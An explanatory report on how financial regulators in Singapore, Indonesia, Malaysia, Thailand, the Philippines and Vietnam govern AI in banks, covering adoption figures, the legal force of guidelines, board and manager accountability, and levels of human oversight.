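# How Southeast Asian financial regulators govern AI in banks and company decisions

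## The regulators, the banks and the kinds of AI they use

Banks in Southeast Asia use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, stop fraudulent payments, summarise documents and, in some cases, carry out whole tasks. The financial regulators of Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines have mostly responded with principles and guidance, and few detailed rules. The guidelines on AI risk that Singapore's regulator issued in October 2026 have the widest reach. They apply to every financial institution it oversees and take effect in stages from October 2027. Here and below, a financial institution is any firm licensed by a financial regulator, such as a bank, insurer or payment firm.

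### Who supervises whom

Singapore's neighbours divide financial regulation among several agencies, but Singapore has a single regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is also the central bank. MAS regulates banking, capital markets, insurance and payments, among other fields (MAS 2026), so one MAS document about AI can apply to a bank, its stockbroking arm and its insurance subsidiary.

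| Country | Banks | Payment firms | Insurers | Securities firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | MAS | MAS | MAS | MAS |
| Indonesia | Financial Services Authority (OJK) | Bank Indonesia | OJK | OJK |
| Malaysia | Bank Negara Malaysia (BNM) | BNM | BNM | Securities Commission Malaysia |
| Thailand | Bank of Thailand (BOT) | BOT | Office of Insurance Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission |
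| Philippines | Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas (BSP) | BSP | Insurance Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Vietnam | State Bank of Vietnam | State Bank of Vietnam | Ministry of Finance | State Securities Commission, part of the Ministry of Finance |

Indonesia comes closest to Singapore's arrangement. OJK took over bank supervision from Bank Indonesia, the central bank, at the end of 2013, and its market statistics for June 2026 range from mutual funds to financial derivatives and carbon trading. OJK has broad powers, but it addressed its guide to AI governance to commercial banks (OJK, 2025).

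In Thailand, the law limits which firms the BOT's AI guidelines cover. According to Mondaq's *Thailand issues AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers*, they apply to institutions under the Financial Institution Business Act and payment providers under the Payment Systems Act. A Thai group that owns a bank, an insurer and a brokerage answers to three regulators, and the BOT's guidelines cover only the bank. If all three businesses use the same chatbot, its supervisor depends on which business the customer is dealing with.

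### Three kinds of AI

In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit for managing AI risk, which a consortium of banks, insurers and other firms helped write. It covers traditional AI, generative AI and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). In a bank, traditional AI mostly means predictive models.

A predictive model turns data about a customer or a transaction into a number or a category. To build a credit score, a bank collects records of past borrowers (income, debts, missed payments) and whether each one repaid. Software then searches for the formula that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not, and the bank applies it to new applicants. The output is usually a probability of default, which is the chance that a borrower will stop paying within a period such as a year.

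Fraud models work in much the same way, but they check payments and do so within a fraction of a second. Even a good model flags many honest customers, because fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it will stop 90 frauds and 999 honest payments, or about eleven honest payments for each fraud. More data can improve that ratio. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which MAS combines data from five banks to spot risky accounts and transactions earlier. Money-laundering models raise alerts in a similar way, and bank staff investigate them before deciding whether to report a customer to the authorities.

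Putri (2026) reported in *Perbankan Memperluas Penggunaan AI, Ini Manfaat yang Bisa Dirasakan Nasabah* that two Indonesian banks, the large private bank BCA and the digital bank Bank Jago, were extending their use of AI in customer service, credit and fraud detection. Bank Jago had set aside 5 billion rupiah for AI, roughly US$275,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate, which is a small sum for a bank.

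Generative AI produces text, code or images, usually with a large model that the bank gets from an outside supplier. Rowena (2025), in *6 Out of 10 Financial Firms Are Betting on AI*, reported that most Malaysian financial firms were using it first for internal work, such as answering staff questions with chatbots and onboarding new employees. Customers use generative AI through chat assistants. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, launched DBS Joy, an assistant for corporate clients, in November 2025. KPMG's *AI in banking sector 2026* (2026) credits it with a rise of more than 23% in customer satisfaction since February 2025. February was nine months before the launch, so the figure presumably includes a pilot, and it's hard to know how much of the rise is due to the assistant.

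Generative AI's output is harder to test than a numerical score. A bank can wait a year and count how many of the borrowers it gave a 3% probability of default have defaulted. A contract summary can't be checked against a single number in this way, and it may contain a false statement even if it reads fluently.

An AI agent plans and carries out actions through other software. It is typically a language model with a goal and access to tools, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. Krungsri's *Banks in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), from the research arm of a Thai bank, distinguishes agents from generative AI by this ability to plan and act, since generative AI only creates content in response to a prompt. The distinction is less clear in practice. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) describes agents that review documents,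 write structured assessments and personalise advice for customers, and a generative tool that cannot act could do most of that. FinTech Global's *MAS launches AI risk handbook for financial firms* adds fraud detection and credit decisions, where an agent could block someone's payment or refuse them a loan.

### One loan application

A hypothetical loan application shows where a bank uses each kind of AI. Aisyah, who runs a food stall in Kuala Lumpur, applies for RM50,000 (Malaysian ringgit) through her bank's app.

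The app first uses a predictive model to compare a photograph of her identity card with her face. A second predictive model then scores the application for signs of fraud, such as a phone that has already sent in ten applications under ten names.

Aisyah is self-employed and has no payslip, so she uploads six months of bank statements. A generative AI tool extracts her monthly takings and writes a half-page summary of her finances. The extracted figures go into the credit-scoring model, which returns a probability of default of 3%. Suppose the bank expects to lose 60% of whatever a defaulting borrower owes. Its expected loss on the loan is:

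0.03 × 0.60 × RM50,000 = RM900

The bank builds that RM900 into the interest rate, or refuses the loan if the probability is above its limit. A loan officer looks at the score and the summary, then decides. Generative AI may draft the letter telling Aisyah the result.

So far, a person or software that follows a fixed sequence has taken the file from one step to the next. An agent could take over that job. It might notice that the March statement is missing, ask Aisyah for it, order a credit bureau report, run the scoring model and fill in the approval form. If its mandate (the written limits within which it may act) is wide enough, it could also approve the loan and pay out the money.

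Suppose the generative tool misreads monthly takings of RM6,000 as RM60,000. The scoring model works as intended and returns a very low probability of default. A loan officer would probably question whether a food stall takes RM60,000 a month, but an AI agent might pay out the loan. Chong Han Hwee, the chief risk officer of the Malaysian bank RHB, made the general point in Focus Malaysia's *Study*, a July 2026 report on AI in Malaysian banks, that risks arise in the data, human use and the decisions that follow, as well as in the model itself.

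### How many banks use AI

Malaysia has the best official figures. BNM interviewed selected firms during 2024 and surveyed the whole industry. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported the main results from BNM's discussion paper of August 2025. In 2024, 71% of banks and development finance institutions (state-backed lenders with a policy purpose) had at least one AI application, up from 56% a year earlier. Among insurers and takaful operators, which sell Islamic insurance, the share rose from 58% to 77%.

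Press reports give different numbers of responses, 1,207 in The Sun and 120 in Rowena. The figure of 120 fits a country with a few dozen banks and a few dozen insurers much better, and 1,207 could be a misreading of "120" followed by a footnote mark. Rowena also misreported the banks' result as an increase of over 56%, when it rose 15 percentage points from 56%.

The measure itself is a bigger problem, because "at least one application" puts a bank with one internal chatbot in the same group as a bank that scores every borrower by machine. Rowena's breakdown by function gives more detail. Customer analytics and marketing had the most projects, mostly in limited deployment, while internal operations had the most in full deployment. No firm had fully deployed AI in managing capital and liquidity or in reviewing insurance claims. Most applications assisted staff and did not replace their decisions.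 Banks saw greater risk in internal generative AI than in older kinds of AI.

In July 2026, BNM's governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, said that "more than 70%" of providers had at least one AI application (Ghaffour 2026, *Advancing banking, governance and financial innovation in Malaysia and Asia*). He was probably repeating the 2024 result, not reporting a new measurement, but he also took the industry's responses to BNM's paper as a sign that adoption was accelerating.

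For the study that Focus Malaysia covered, the Asian Institute of Chartered Bankers and the research firm Ecosystm surveyed 87 senior leaders at Malaysian banks and development finance institutions. Only 25% of organisations trusted AI output enough to make key business decisions with it, and only 33% had structured AI governance and model risk management. The sample is small, and the answers are the leaders' own opinions of their institutions. Even so, the use of AI in Malaysian banking clearly does not mean that banks rely on it for important decisions.

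The recent figures for Singapore come from Finastra, a company that sells banking software. Its *Singapore banks surge ahead on AI deployment, modernization, and customer experience* (2026) ranks the country above the global average on AI adoption and readiness. The survey behind it covered more than 1,500 managers and executives in 11 markets, according to Fintech News Singapore's *AI reaches mainstream adoption in finance, Singapore leads in payment use cases*. AI-Radar's *Singapore guida l'adozione enterprise dell'AI nei servizi finanziari* reports that nearly two-thirds of Singapore institutions had AI in production and that 73% had introduced or improved AI in payments over the previous 12 months, against 38% globally.

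These figures need some caution. Finastra has an interest in the result, and managers who answer technology surveys may work at firms that are keener on technology. Definitions matter at least as much. AI-Radar reports that 43% of Singapore institutions use AI to improve compliance, while KPMG reports that 92% use AI-driven compliance tools. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. QA Financial's *Meteoric rise of AI in Asian banks turns into major resilience test* quotes MAS as saying that adoption "varies hugely" among the country's financial institutions.

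Recent Indonesian surveys measure concerns about AI and readiness for it, not the share of banks that use it. *Risiko Kebocoran Data Jadi Tantangan Utama Adopsi AI di Perbankan* (Disa, 2026) reports on a survey of 91 respondents at 35 institutions by the bank association Perbanas, IBM and the firm K&A. Data privacy was a main risk for 82% of respondents, cybersecurity for 44% and regulatory compliance for 41%. In November, *Ramai Serangan Siber Melalui AI, Survei : Kesiapan Adopsi AI Industri Keuangan Rendah* (Suheriadi, 2026) covered a second survey, supported by IBM and Perbanas. It scored the financial industry's readiness at 2.80 out of 5 for data and 2.70 for AI, among the lowest scores in the survey.

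Thailand's figure for AI use covers the whole economy. Two state agencies, the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) and the National Science and Technology Development Agency, surveyed organisations in 2024. Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms* reports that 17.8% used AI, up from 15% the year before, and another 73.3% planned to. ETDA's *AI Readiness Measurement* (2024) defines readiness across five areas: strategy, data and infrastructure, people, technology, and governance. Adoption among Thai banks is very likely much higher than 17.8%, but the survey doesn't show by how much, and the figure isn't comparable with Malaysia's 71%.

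### Four terms and three problems

A *principles-based framework* states the outcome a firm must reach and leaves the method largely to the firm. MAS expects a bank's board and senior management to oversee AI risk effectively, with clear accountability. The bank decides whether that takes a new committee, a new executive or another agenda item. A detailed rule might instead require every bank to set up a five-person committee that meets monthly. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that respondents to MAS's industry consultation expressed "strong support" for principles, which leave firms more room.

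A *supervisory expectation* is conduct that a regulator looks for when it examines a firm, but failing to meet it is not automatically an offence. Suppose examiners find that a Singapore bank keeps no list of its AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaking MAS guidelines is not a crime and brings no civil penalty, but may affect how risky MAS judges the bank to be. MAS may also require the bank to create the list.

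*Proportionality* means that controls should grow with the size of the risk. A model used to refuse mortgages needs a more thorough check than a tool that sorts staff emails. The BSP's principles are voluntary, and Baker McKenzie's *Philippines BSP releases AI governance framework* (2026) says they help institutions build frameworks in proportion to their operations. Cigaral's *BSP sets AI governance framework for banks* says the frameworks should also be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the AI systems. A rural bank with one chatbot can therefore do less than a national bank with hundreds of models.

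*Model risk* is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. If a bank makes 10,000 loans like Aisyah's and estimates a 3% probability of default, it expects to lose RM9 million. If the true probability is 6%, it will lose about RM18 million, and it will have charged too little interest on every loan. This can happen even when the formula contains no mistake, for example if the bank built its score on salaried workers and then applied it to stall owners.

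Model risk is one of three problems that the region's frameworks address, along with accountability and explanation. All three arise when the bank turns Aisyah down. She may want to know who is responsible for the decision. Ghaffour says that in Malaysia the people who govern and lead the bank are, because responsibility "cannot be delegated to an algorithm". The Asian Banker's *Philippine banks weigh AI's shift from adoption to operating model transformation* reports that a speaker at a 2026 meeting of Philippine bankers took the same view where a technology supplier is involved. Aisyah may also ask why the bank refused her, which is a question of explanation. Model risk arises because her score may have been wrong.

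Making a model easier to explain can make its predictions less accurate. Ghaffour pointed out that the models with the most analytical power are often among the hardest to explain, validate or challenge. A bank could score Aisyah with a short formula that a loan officer can read out to her, but the formula might predict defaults less well than a model with thousands of interacting terms. In that case, the bank would refuse some applicants who would have repaid, even though it could clearly explain each refusal.

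## What each regulator has issued and how far it binds

Few of the binding rules for banks in Southeast Asia mention AI. Regulators in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines have issued guidance on it, and Malaysia's central bank has published a discussion paper. Vietnam has passed a law that covers AI in every industry. The guidance carries no penalties of its own, but regulators can still act against a bank that ignores it.

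The consequences for that bank depend partly on the legal form of the text. In Singapore, Acts of Parliament and the regulations under them are law. MAS can also issue a notice, which binds a whole class of firms, or a directive, which usually binds a single firm. Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* explains that breaching regulations or directions is a criminal offence. Guidelines are weaker, and Baker McKenzie describes them in its account of the outsourcing rules as "a set of principles or best practice standards".

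Indonesia's OJK issues regulations (Peraturan OJK, or POJK), which bind the firms they name, and guides, which aren't binding. Malaysia's BNM puts both kinds of text in one document, marking paragraphs "S" for standards that firms must meet and "G" for guidance that they may follow.

### The FEAT principles

In November 2018, MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI and data analytics to make decisions. The text was one of the earliest on AI by any financial regulator and contains 14 principles, according to the law firm Linklaters.

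Four principles concern fairness. A firm should not systematically disadvantage a person or group unless it can justify the decision, and it should be able to justify using personal attributes, such as age or sex, as inputs. It should regularly review its data and models for accuracy and unintended bias. It should also review the decisions to check that the models behave as intended.

The only two ethics principles are that the firm's use of AI should fit its own values and codes of conduct, and that decisions relying on AI should meet at least the ethical standard the firm applies to decisions by people.

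The five accountability principles cover the firm's internal organisation and its customers. Someone with the right authority inside the firm should approve the use of AI in decisions, and management and the board should know about it. The firm is accountable for models it buys as well as those it builds. Customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review, and the reviewer should consider any relevant, verified data the customer supplies.

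Under the last three, on transparency, a firm should tell customers in its general communications that it uses AI. If a customer asks, the firm should explain which data it used, how they affected the decision, and what consequences the decision may have for the customer.

Suppose a bank in Singapore refuses a loan to a stall owner like Aisyah because its software has read her monthly takings of $6,000 as $600. Under FEAT she could ask which data the bank used and send in the correct statement, which the bank would have to take into account when it reviewed the decision. FEAT would help her much less if the data were right but she thought the decision unfair. A lender might find that applicants from a certain district default more often, and mark down everyone who lives there. The principles allow this if the lender can justify it, but they don't settle whether a statistical link is enough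 justification.

FEAT is voluntary. Firms have no deadlines or reporting requirements, and MAS does not fine them for falling short of it. A bank could agree with all 14 principles and still not know how to check its credit score for bias, so from 2019 MAS backed an industry consortium, Veritas, that developed methods for testing models against the principles.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines

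Indonesia had a binding rule on bank technology before it had any guidance on AI in finance. OJK issued regulation POJK 11/2022 in July 2022, and it took effect that October. It covers how commercial banks run their information technology, including governance, cyber security and the use of outside suppliers. A credit-scoring model is information technology, so a bank that runs one badly may break the regulation, even though it isn't a rule about AI. OJK's administrative sanctions start with a written warning.

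OJK launched Indonesia's first text on AI in finance, a code of ethics for fintech firms, with the industry's associations in late 2023. Under the code, AI should be consistent with Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, as well as beneficial, fair and accountable, transparent and explainable, and robust and secure. The code is voluntary, like FEAT, but gives firms less to act on than FEAT does, because few systems would clearly fail a test of being "beneficial".

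OJK issued its guide to AI governance for commercial banks on 29 April 2025. The guide sets out how OJK thinks banks should manage AI. Because it is only a guide, breaking it is not in itself a breach of regulation, but OJK can enforce POJK 11/2022 if a bank's poor management of AI is also poor management of technology.

BNM published its discussion paper on 5 August 2025. The paper has the least force of the regulators' texts covered here, because BNM uses discussion papers only to ask for views. It normally follows them with an exposure draft of proposed rules and then a policy document containing the final ones. In July 2026 its governor was still talking about the industry's responses to the paper.

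Malaysian banks do have binding rules on technology, in BNM's policy document *Risk Management in Technology*, which has applied since January 2020 and was revised in November 2025. Its "S" paragraphs are enforceable, and BNM can impose monetary penalties for breaches. Malaysia therefore regulates the technology around a model more firmly than the decisions the model makes. BNM can apply this document if a cyberattack takes down the system that scores Aisyah's application. If the system works but scores stall owners too harshly, BNM would have to rely on more general rules, such as its policy on the fair treatment of customers.

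Thailand's guidelines came out on 12 September 2025, a few weeks after BNM's paper. They are voluntary, but the BOT has separate, binding rules on information technology risk, an arrangement close to OJK's.

The Philippines joined this group in 2026, when the BSP released its voluntary AI principles. Philippine banks were already under binding rules on information technology risk, set out in the BSP's Circular 808 of 2013.

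The central banks of Cambodia and Brunei don't appear to have issued any text specifically on AI in finance. The National Bank of Cambodia's closest text is its 2019 guidelines on technology risk. Brunei's technology regulator has issued a general guide to AI governance and ethics.

### The MAS Guidelines of October 2026

MAS opened its consultation on AI risk guidelines on 13 November 2025. According to its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), the proposed Guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and "set out MAS' supervisory expectations". Their legal status would therefore be weaker than that of a notice, which MAS could have issued instead to make each breach an offence.

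The industry had until 31 January 2026 to reply. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks in Asia, wrote on 30 January that its members strongly supported MAS's objective of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting financial stability, consumers and market integrity. This is weak evidence that the industry liked the details, since trade associations often open that way before listing the changes they want.

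While MAS worked on the final text, the industry consortium MindForge published a handbook to help firms apply it. Linklaters describes the handbook as a companion to the proposed Guidelines. It is part of a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026, developed by a consortium with 24 members according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The handbook gives practical advice and adds no expectations. It may still matter, because a bank that does much less than it recommends could find it hard to explain why.

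MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. The main change in timing was an extra year for part of the text. MAS had originally proposed a transition of 12 months for the whole document, according to Linklaters. The final schedule, as Tan reports it, has two dates:

- Sections 3 and 4 apply from 7 October 2027. They cover oversight by the board and senior management, and the systems and policies a firm uses to manage AI risk.
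- Sections 5 and 6 apply by 7 October 2028. They cover controls over the life cycle of an AI system, from development to retirement, and the skills and resources a firm needs.

The order makes sense because a bank can't apply controls in proportion to risk until it knows which AI systems it has and which ones matter most. But it leaves a one-year gap. In early 2028, MAS will expect a bank to have clear lines of responsibility for AI, but the bank could still be building the controls that the responsible people are supposed to oversee. FEAT and MAS's expectations on technology risk apply in the meantime.

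Digital Policy Alert lists both dates as when "requirements" enter into force, but that word is too strong for guidelines. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) describes them more accurately, reporting that firms may tailor their approach to their own risk profile.

The Guidelines may also reach beyond Singapore, since they apply at group level according to Digital Policy Alert's summary. The Singapore banks OCBC and UOB own banks in Malaysia and Indonesia, so a Malaysian subsidiary could end up following MAS's expectations on AI through its parent before BNM has set any of its own.

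MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027, this time on whether firms need more guidance for AI agents. It has also proposed a change to its binding rules. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* explains that firms would have to consider threats associated with the use of AI when they assess the risks to their information technology. The duty would cover threats to systems, not fairness or explanation. But because it would be in a notice, ignoring it would be an offence, unlike ignoring the AI Guidelines.

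### General AI laws and the ASEAN guide

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, with the heaviest duties applying to high-risk systems. Financial firms have until 1 September 2027 to make systems that were already running comply. Vietnamese banks therefore face legal duties on AI that banks in Singapore don't, although banks in Singapore have much more detailed guidance on what a financial regulator wants. The law's practical effect will depend on which bank systems are classed as high-risk, and it will matter a great deal to lenders if credit scoring is one of them.

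Malaysia's government has been preparing an AI Governance Bill, which it planned to bring to Parliament in June 2026. The bill would not be binding until Parliament passed it and it came into force. Malaysia's national guidelines on AI governance and ethics, issued in September 2024, are voluntary.

If a general AI law passed, BNM could rely on it for matters such as explanation and bias, or add its own rules for banks. Two sets of rules would cover more, but a bank might have to classify the same credit model on two different scales, one for the law and one for BNM.

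The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, robustness and reliability, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, and accountability and integrity. The guide also advises organisations on internal governance, how much human involvement a decision needs, running AI systems, and communicating with the people those systems affect. ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025.

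The ASEAN guide is voluntary for governments as well as companies, unlike a European Union regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Its influence will probably be indirect, through officials who borrow its vocabulary when they write national texts. The guide clearly overlaps with FEAT, and Singapore had already been using similar language for more than five years when the ministers met.

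| Country | Instrument | Date | Scope | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | FEAT principles | November 2018 | Financial firms that use AI and data analytics in decisions | Voluntary |
| Malaysia | *Risk Management in Technology* | In force January 2020, revised November 2025 | Banks, insurers and other firms under BNM | Binding where marked "S" |
| Indonesia | POJK 11/2022 | July 2022 | Commercial banks | Binding |
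| Indonesia | AI code of ethics | Late 2023 | Fintech firms | Voluntary |
| ASEAN | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Organisations in any industry | Voluntary |
| Indonesia | OJK guide | 29 April 2025 | Commercial banks | Guidance |
| Malaysia | BNM discussion paper | 5 August 2025 | Financial sector | None, asks for views |
| Thailand | BOT guidelines | 12 September 2025 | Financial institutions and payment providers under the BOT | Voluntary |
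| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force 1 March 2026 | All industries | Binding |
| Philippines | BSP principles | 2026 | Institutions under the BSP | Voluntary |
| Singapore | MAS Guidelines | Issued 7 October 2026, apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | All financial institutions | Supervisory expectation |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | In preparation | General | None until it becomes law |

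### How guidance without penalties still binds

If MAS examined a Singapore bank in early 2028, the sections on oversight and risk management would already apply. If the bank had no list of its AI systems, the examiners would record this as a finding, and the bank's management would have to reply with a plan and a date for fixing it.

Most cases would probably end there, because few banks want to argue with their regulator. If this bank does nothing, MAS can count the finding against it when rating its risk. MAS last revised its published framework for these ratings in March 2024 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes revised Framework for Impact and Risk Assessment of Financial Institutions*, 2024). The framework considers both how much damage a firm's failure would do and how likely the firm is to get into difficulty, and the result determines how closely MAS supervises it. A worse rating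 can cost the bank money, in staff time for extra examinations and possibly in additional capital.

MAS can also require specific measures. Under its outsourcing guidelines, Baker McKenzie explains, it may order a firm to change its arrangement with a supplier or bring the service back in-house. It may also contact the firm's regulators in other countries, so a foreign bank's home supervisor can learn of a weakness at its Singapore branch. The AI Guidelines have the same legal form, so MAS could presumably take the same steps under them.

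The last step is a direction under statute. MAS might tell the bank in writing to complete its list by 30 June and to put no new AI system into use until then. The direction is legally binding, and disobeying it is an offence. MAS would issue it only because the bank fell short of the guidelines, but that shortfall would not itself be the offence.

Guidelines can also matter in court. LawPlayer's *Section 165* reproduces a provision of Singapore's Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 on guidelines that MAS issues under one Part of the Act. Breaching such a guideline is not in itself a crime, but either side in a civil or criminal case can rely on the breach as "tending to establish or negate any liability". This would help a customer suing over a faulty AI decision if the provision applied. The AI Guidelines cover all financial institutions, and it is far from clear that they fall under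 that Part. A different provision, also on LawPlayer, lets MAS withdraw its approval of a "relevant financial institution" that has failed to comply with a guideline. It covers only firms that meet its definition of that term, but it shows that Parliament can attach a severe consequence to a guideline.

Supervisors elsewhere can put similar pressure on banks. OJK gives each bank a soundness rating from 1 to 5, and governance counts towards it. An OJK examiner who finds a badly run credit model could mark the bank down for governance or cite POJK 11/2022, without treating the AI guide as law. A BNM examiner could similarly cite an "S" paragraph on technology risk. The pressure is weaker where the problem is specific to AI, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers even though the bank's servers are working properly. The binding technology rules cover such cases less fully, so the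 examiner has to rely on persuasion or on general duties to customers.

How far any of these documents binds a firm in practice depends on whether an examiner checks. A large bank deals with its supervisors constantly and can expect to be asked about its AI. A small payment firm may go years without a visit, so for that firm a guideline is much closer to ordinary advice.

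## Who answers for an AI decision inside a bank

If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank answers to the customer and the regulator, since a model can't be sued or disciplined. Inside the bank, regulators expect responsibility to run from the board, through senior managers, to the person in charge of the system. Their texts differ mainly in how much detail they give about these roles and in whether the bank must decide in advance which manager is responsible.

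### From the board to the system's owner

A bank's board sets its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the bank is willing to take. For AI, the board might require a person to approve any mortgage refusal made by a model. Senior managers turn that decision into policies, budgets and staff. Each AI system then has an owner, usually in the business that uses it. The head of personal lending would own the credit-scoring model and have to explain its mistakes, even if a data science team built it. Validators who had no part in building the system check it, and internal auditors check whether everyone else has done their job.

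In its final Guidelines, MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI, including by setting a clear risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures, as Tan reports. The bank also remains responsible for AI from a supplier, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

The draft of November 2025 went into more detail. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists three duties that MAS proposed for the board and senior management together:

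- They should oversee AI risks, build a suitable risk culture, and make sure that using AI doesn't stop the firm from meeting MAS's other expectations.
- They should make sure that the firm's existing risk frameworks identify, assess and address the risks of AI.
- They should ensure consistent standards, clear accountability and coordination across the firm.

The last part of the first duty matters most to customers. If MAS already expects a bank to treat borrowers fairly, the bank can't excuse an unfair loan refusal by saying that a model made the decision.

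The draft gave these duties to two groups, and the industry wanted a clearer division. ASIFMA called the board's responsibilities "overly granular" and proposed that the board set the tone, strategy and risk appetite, leaving the rest to its committees and senior management. Most boards work this way, because directors who meet every month or two can't review several hundred models. But a board that hears only about strategy may not learn that the bank's reviewers have stopped reading the files, so someone has to decide which facts reach it. ASIFMA also supported AI training for directors, which would help them ask for those facts.

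MAS and ASIFMA disagreed more sharply over committees. MAS proposed that a firm with material overall AI risk set up a dedicated committee drawn from several functions, such as lending, risk, technology and legal. ASIFMA answered that most firms already had suitable bodies, such as a risk or cybersecurity committee, and that MAS should not require a new one. ASIFMA also asked what would count as a "material AI risk", and wanted foreign firms to be allowed to rely on global or regional committees and on a senior risk officer based outside Singapore.

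ASIFMA makes the stronger case on duplication, because a bank gains little from a second committee with the same members. Its request for regional officers is harder to accept, because an officer in Hong Kong who covers eight countries may know little about how a Singapore branch uses a model. MAS could allow regional officers and still expect someone in Singapore to have that knowledge. Xinhua's short summary of the final Guidelines mentions clear accountabilities but not a committee, which doesn't settle whether MAS kept the proposal.

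Banks had been setting up such groups before the draft appeared. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes good practices that MAS saw when it reviewed AI at selected banks, including forums that brought several functions together so that AI risks were not overlooked between departments. According to Linklaters, the first recommendation in the industry handbook that accompanies the Guidelines is a clearly defined operating model with the board and senior management accountable.

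### Roles in Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia

Indonesian banks have two boards. The Board of Directors runs the bank, and the Board of Commissioners supervises the directors. POJK 11/2022, the binding regulation on bank technology, gives both boards duties over information technology and requires banks to have a steering committee that advises the directors on it. The OJK guide extends this arrangement to AI. The existing steering committee could therefore take on the work of an AI committee, although it may be better at judging whether a system runs reliably than whether it treats customers such as stall owners fairly.

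In its guidelines, the BOT also places responsibility for AI on the board and senior management, and expects financial institutions to define who does what. As in Singapore, each institution chooses its own structure.

BNM, by contrast, assigned no new roles in its discussion paper. It started from the position that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Its policy document on technology risk requires a board-level committee to support the board in overseeing technology, and its policy on corporate governance makes the board responsible for how the institution manages risk. So a Malaysian bank's board is already responsible for how the bank manages AI risk, even though BNM has not finished its work on AI.

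The four regulators agree on who is responsible at the top of a bank but say much less about the lower levels. The responsibilities of a system's owner and the clerk who uses it depend mostly on the bank's own policies, and confusion is most likely at these levels. A data science team may think it only supplies a score while the lending team thinks the data scientists vouch for it, so each could honestly hold the other responsible.

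### Rules on named managers

Older rules on individual responsibility close part of this gap. MAS issued its *Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct* in September 2020, and they took effect a year later. MAS wrote them after a decade of banking scandals abroad in which regulators found it hard to hold any particular executive responsible. They apply to the whole business and contain nothing specific to AI.

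MAS set out five outcomes. A firm should clearly identify the senior managers responsible for its core functions. Those managers should be fit for their roles and responsible for the conduct of the business and staff under them. The firm's governance should support them, with clear reporting lines. Staff whose decisions can expose the firm to large risks should also be fit for their roles, with suitable incentives and standards. The firm should promote good conduct among all employees.

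The second outcome matters most for AI. If a clerk in personal lending approves a model's bad decision to refuse a loan, the manager in charge of personal lending is responsible, whether or not that manager knows how the model works. The core functions MAS lists include the heads of business lines and the chief risk, operating and information officers. A credit model could fall under several of them, so the bank has to decide in advance who is responsible for it.

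Like the MAS Guidelines on AI, these guidelines carry no fines of their own. Firms with fewer than 50 staff should still reach the five outcomes, but MAS doesn't ordinarily expect them to follow the detailed guidance, although a small online lender may depend on AI far more than a large bank does. MAS can, however, issue a prohibition order that bars an unfit person from working in the industry. Such an order would be hard to justify against a manager whose model was merely inaccurate, but easier if the manager had ignored repeated warnings.

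Malaysia has the closest equivalent to MAS's regime. BNM proposed "responsibility mapping" in December 2019 and has since issued a policy document on it. A firm assigns each key responsibility to a named senior person, so that BNM can see who holds it. As in Singapore, the map covers the business in general, so the bank must work out where AI fits.

Indonesia and Thailand don't appear to have a comparable map. Their regulators instead control who may hold senior posts. OJK tests whether directors and commissioners are fit and proper before they take office, and it can reassess anyone it links to a serious problem and bar them from senior posts. The BOT approves the directors and top executives of banks and can have them removed. These powers are strong, but checking that directors are competent and honest doesn't establish which of them was responsible for a credit model at a given time.

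### How closely a person must watch

A named manager can't look at every decision, so the bank has to choose how involved a person should be before the AI's output takes effect. Singapore's government set out three degrees of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework*, first published in 2019, and the ASEAN guide later adopted them.

- *Human in the loop.* The AI recommends and a person decides. A loan officer reads the score and the file, then approves or refuses.
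- *Human over the loop.* The AI acts, and a person watches and can step in. Software blocks suspicious payments, and staff can release them or switch the system off.
- *Human out of the loop.* The AI acts and nobody oversees each decision as it happens. At most, a person reviews afterwards, for example by checking a monthly sample of automatic approvals for small credit-limit increases.

The framework tells organisations to choose the level of human oversight by considering how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Cost and speed matter too. In the earlier fraud example, the model blocked 1,089 of 100,000 payments. Staff would need more than 800 hours to spend 30 seconds on every payment, but about 91 hours to spend five minutes on each blocked one. It would be sensible for the bank to let the model block payments first and have staff review the blocked ones promptly.

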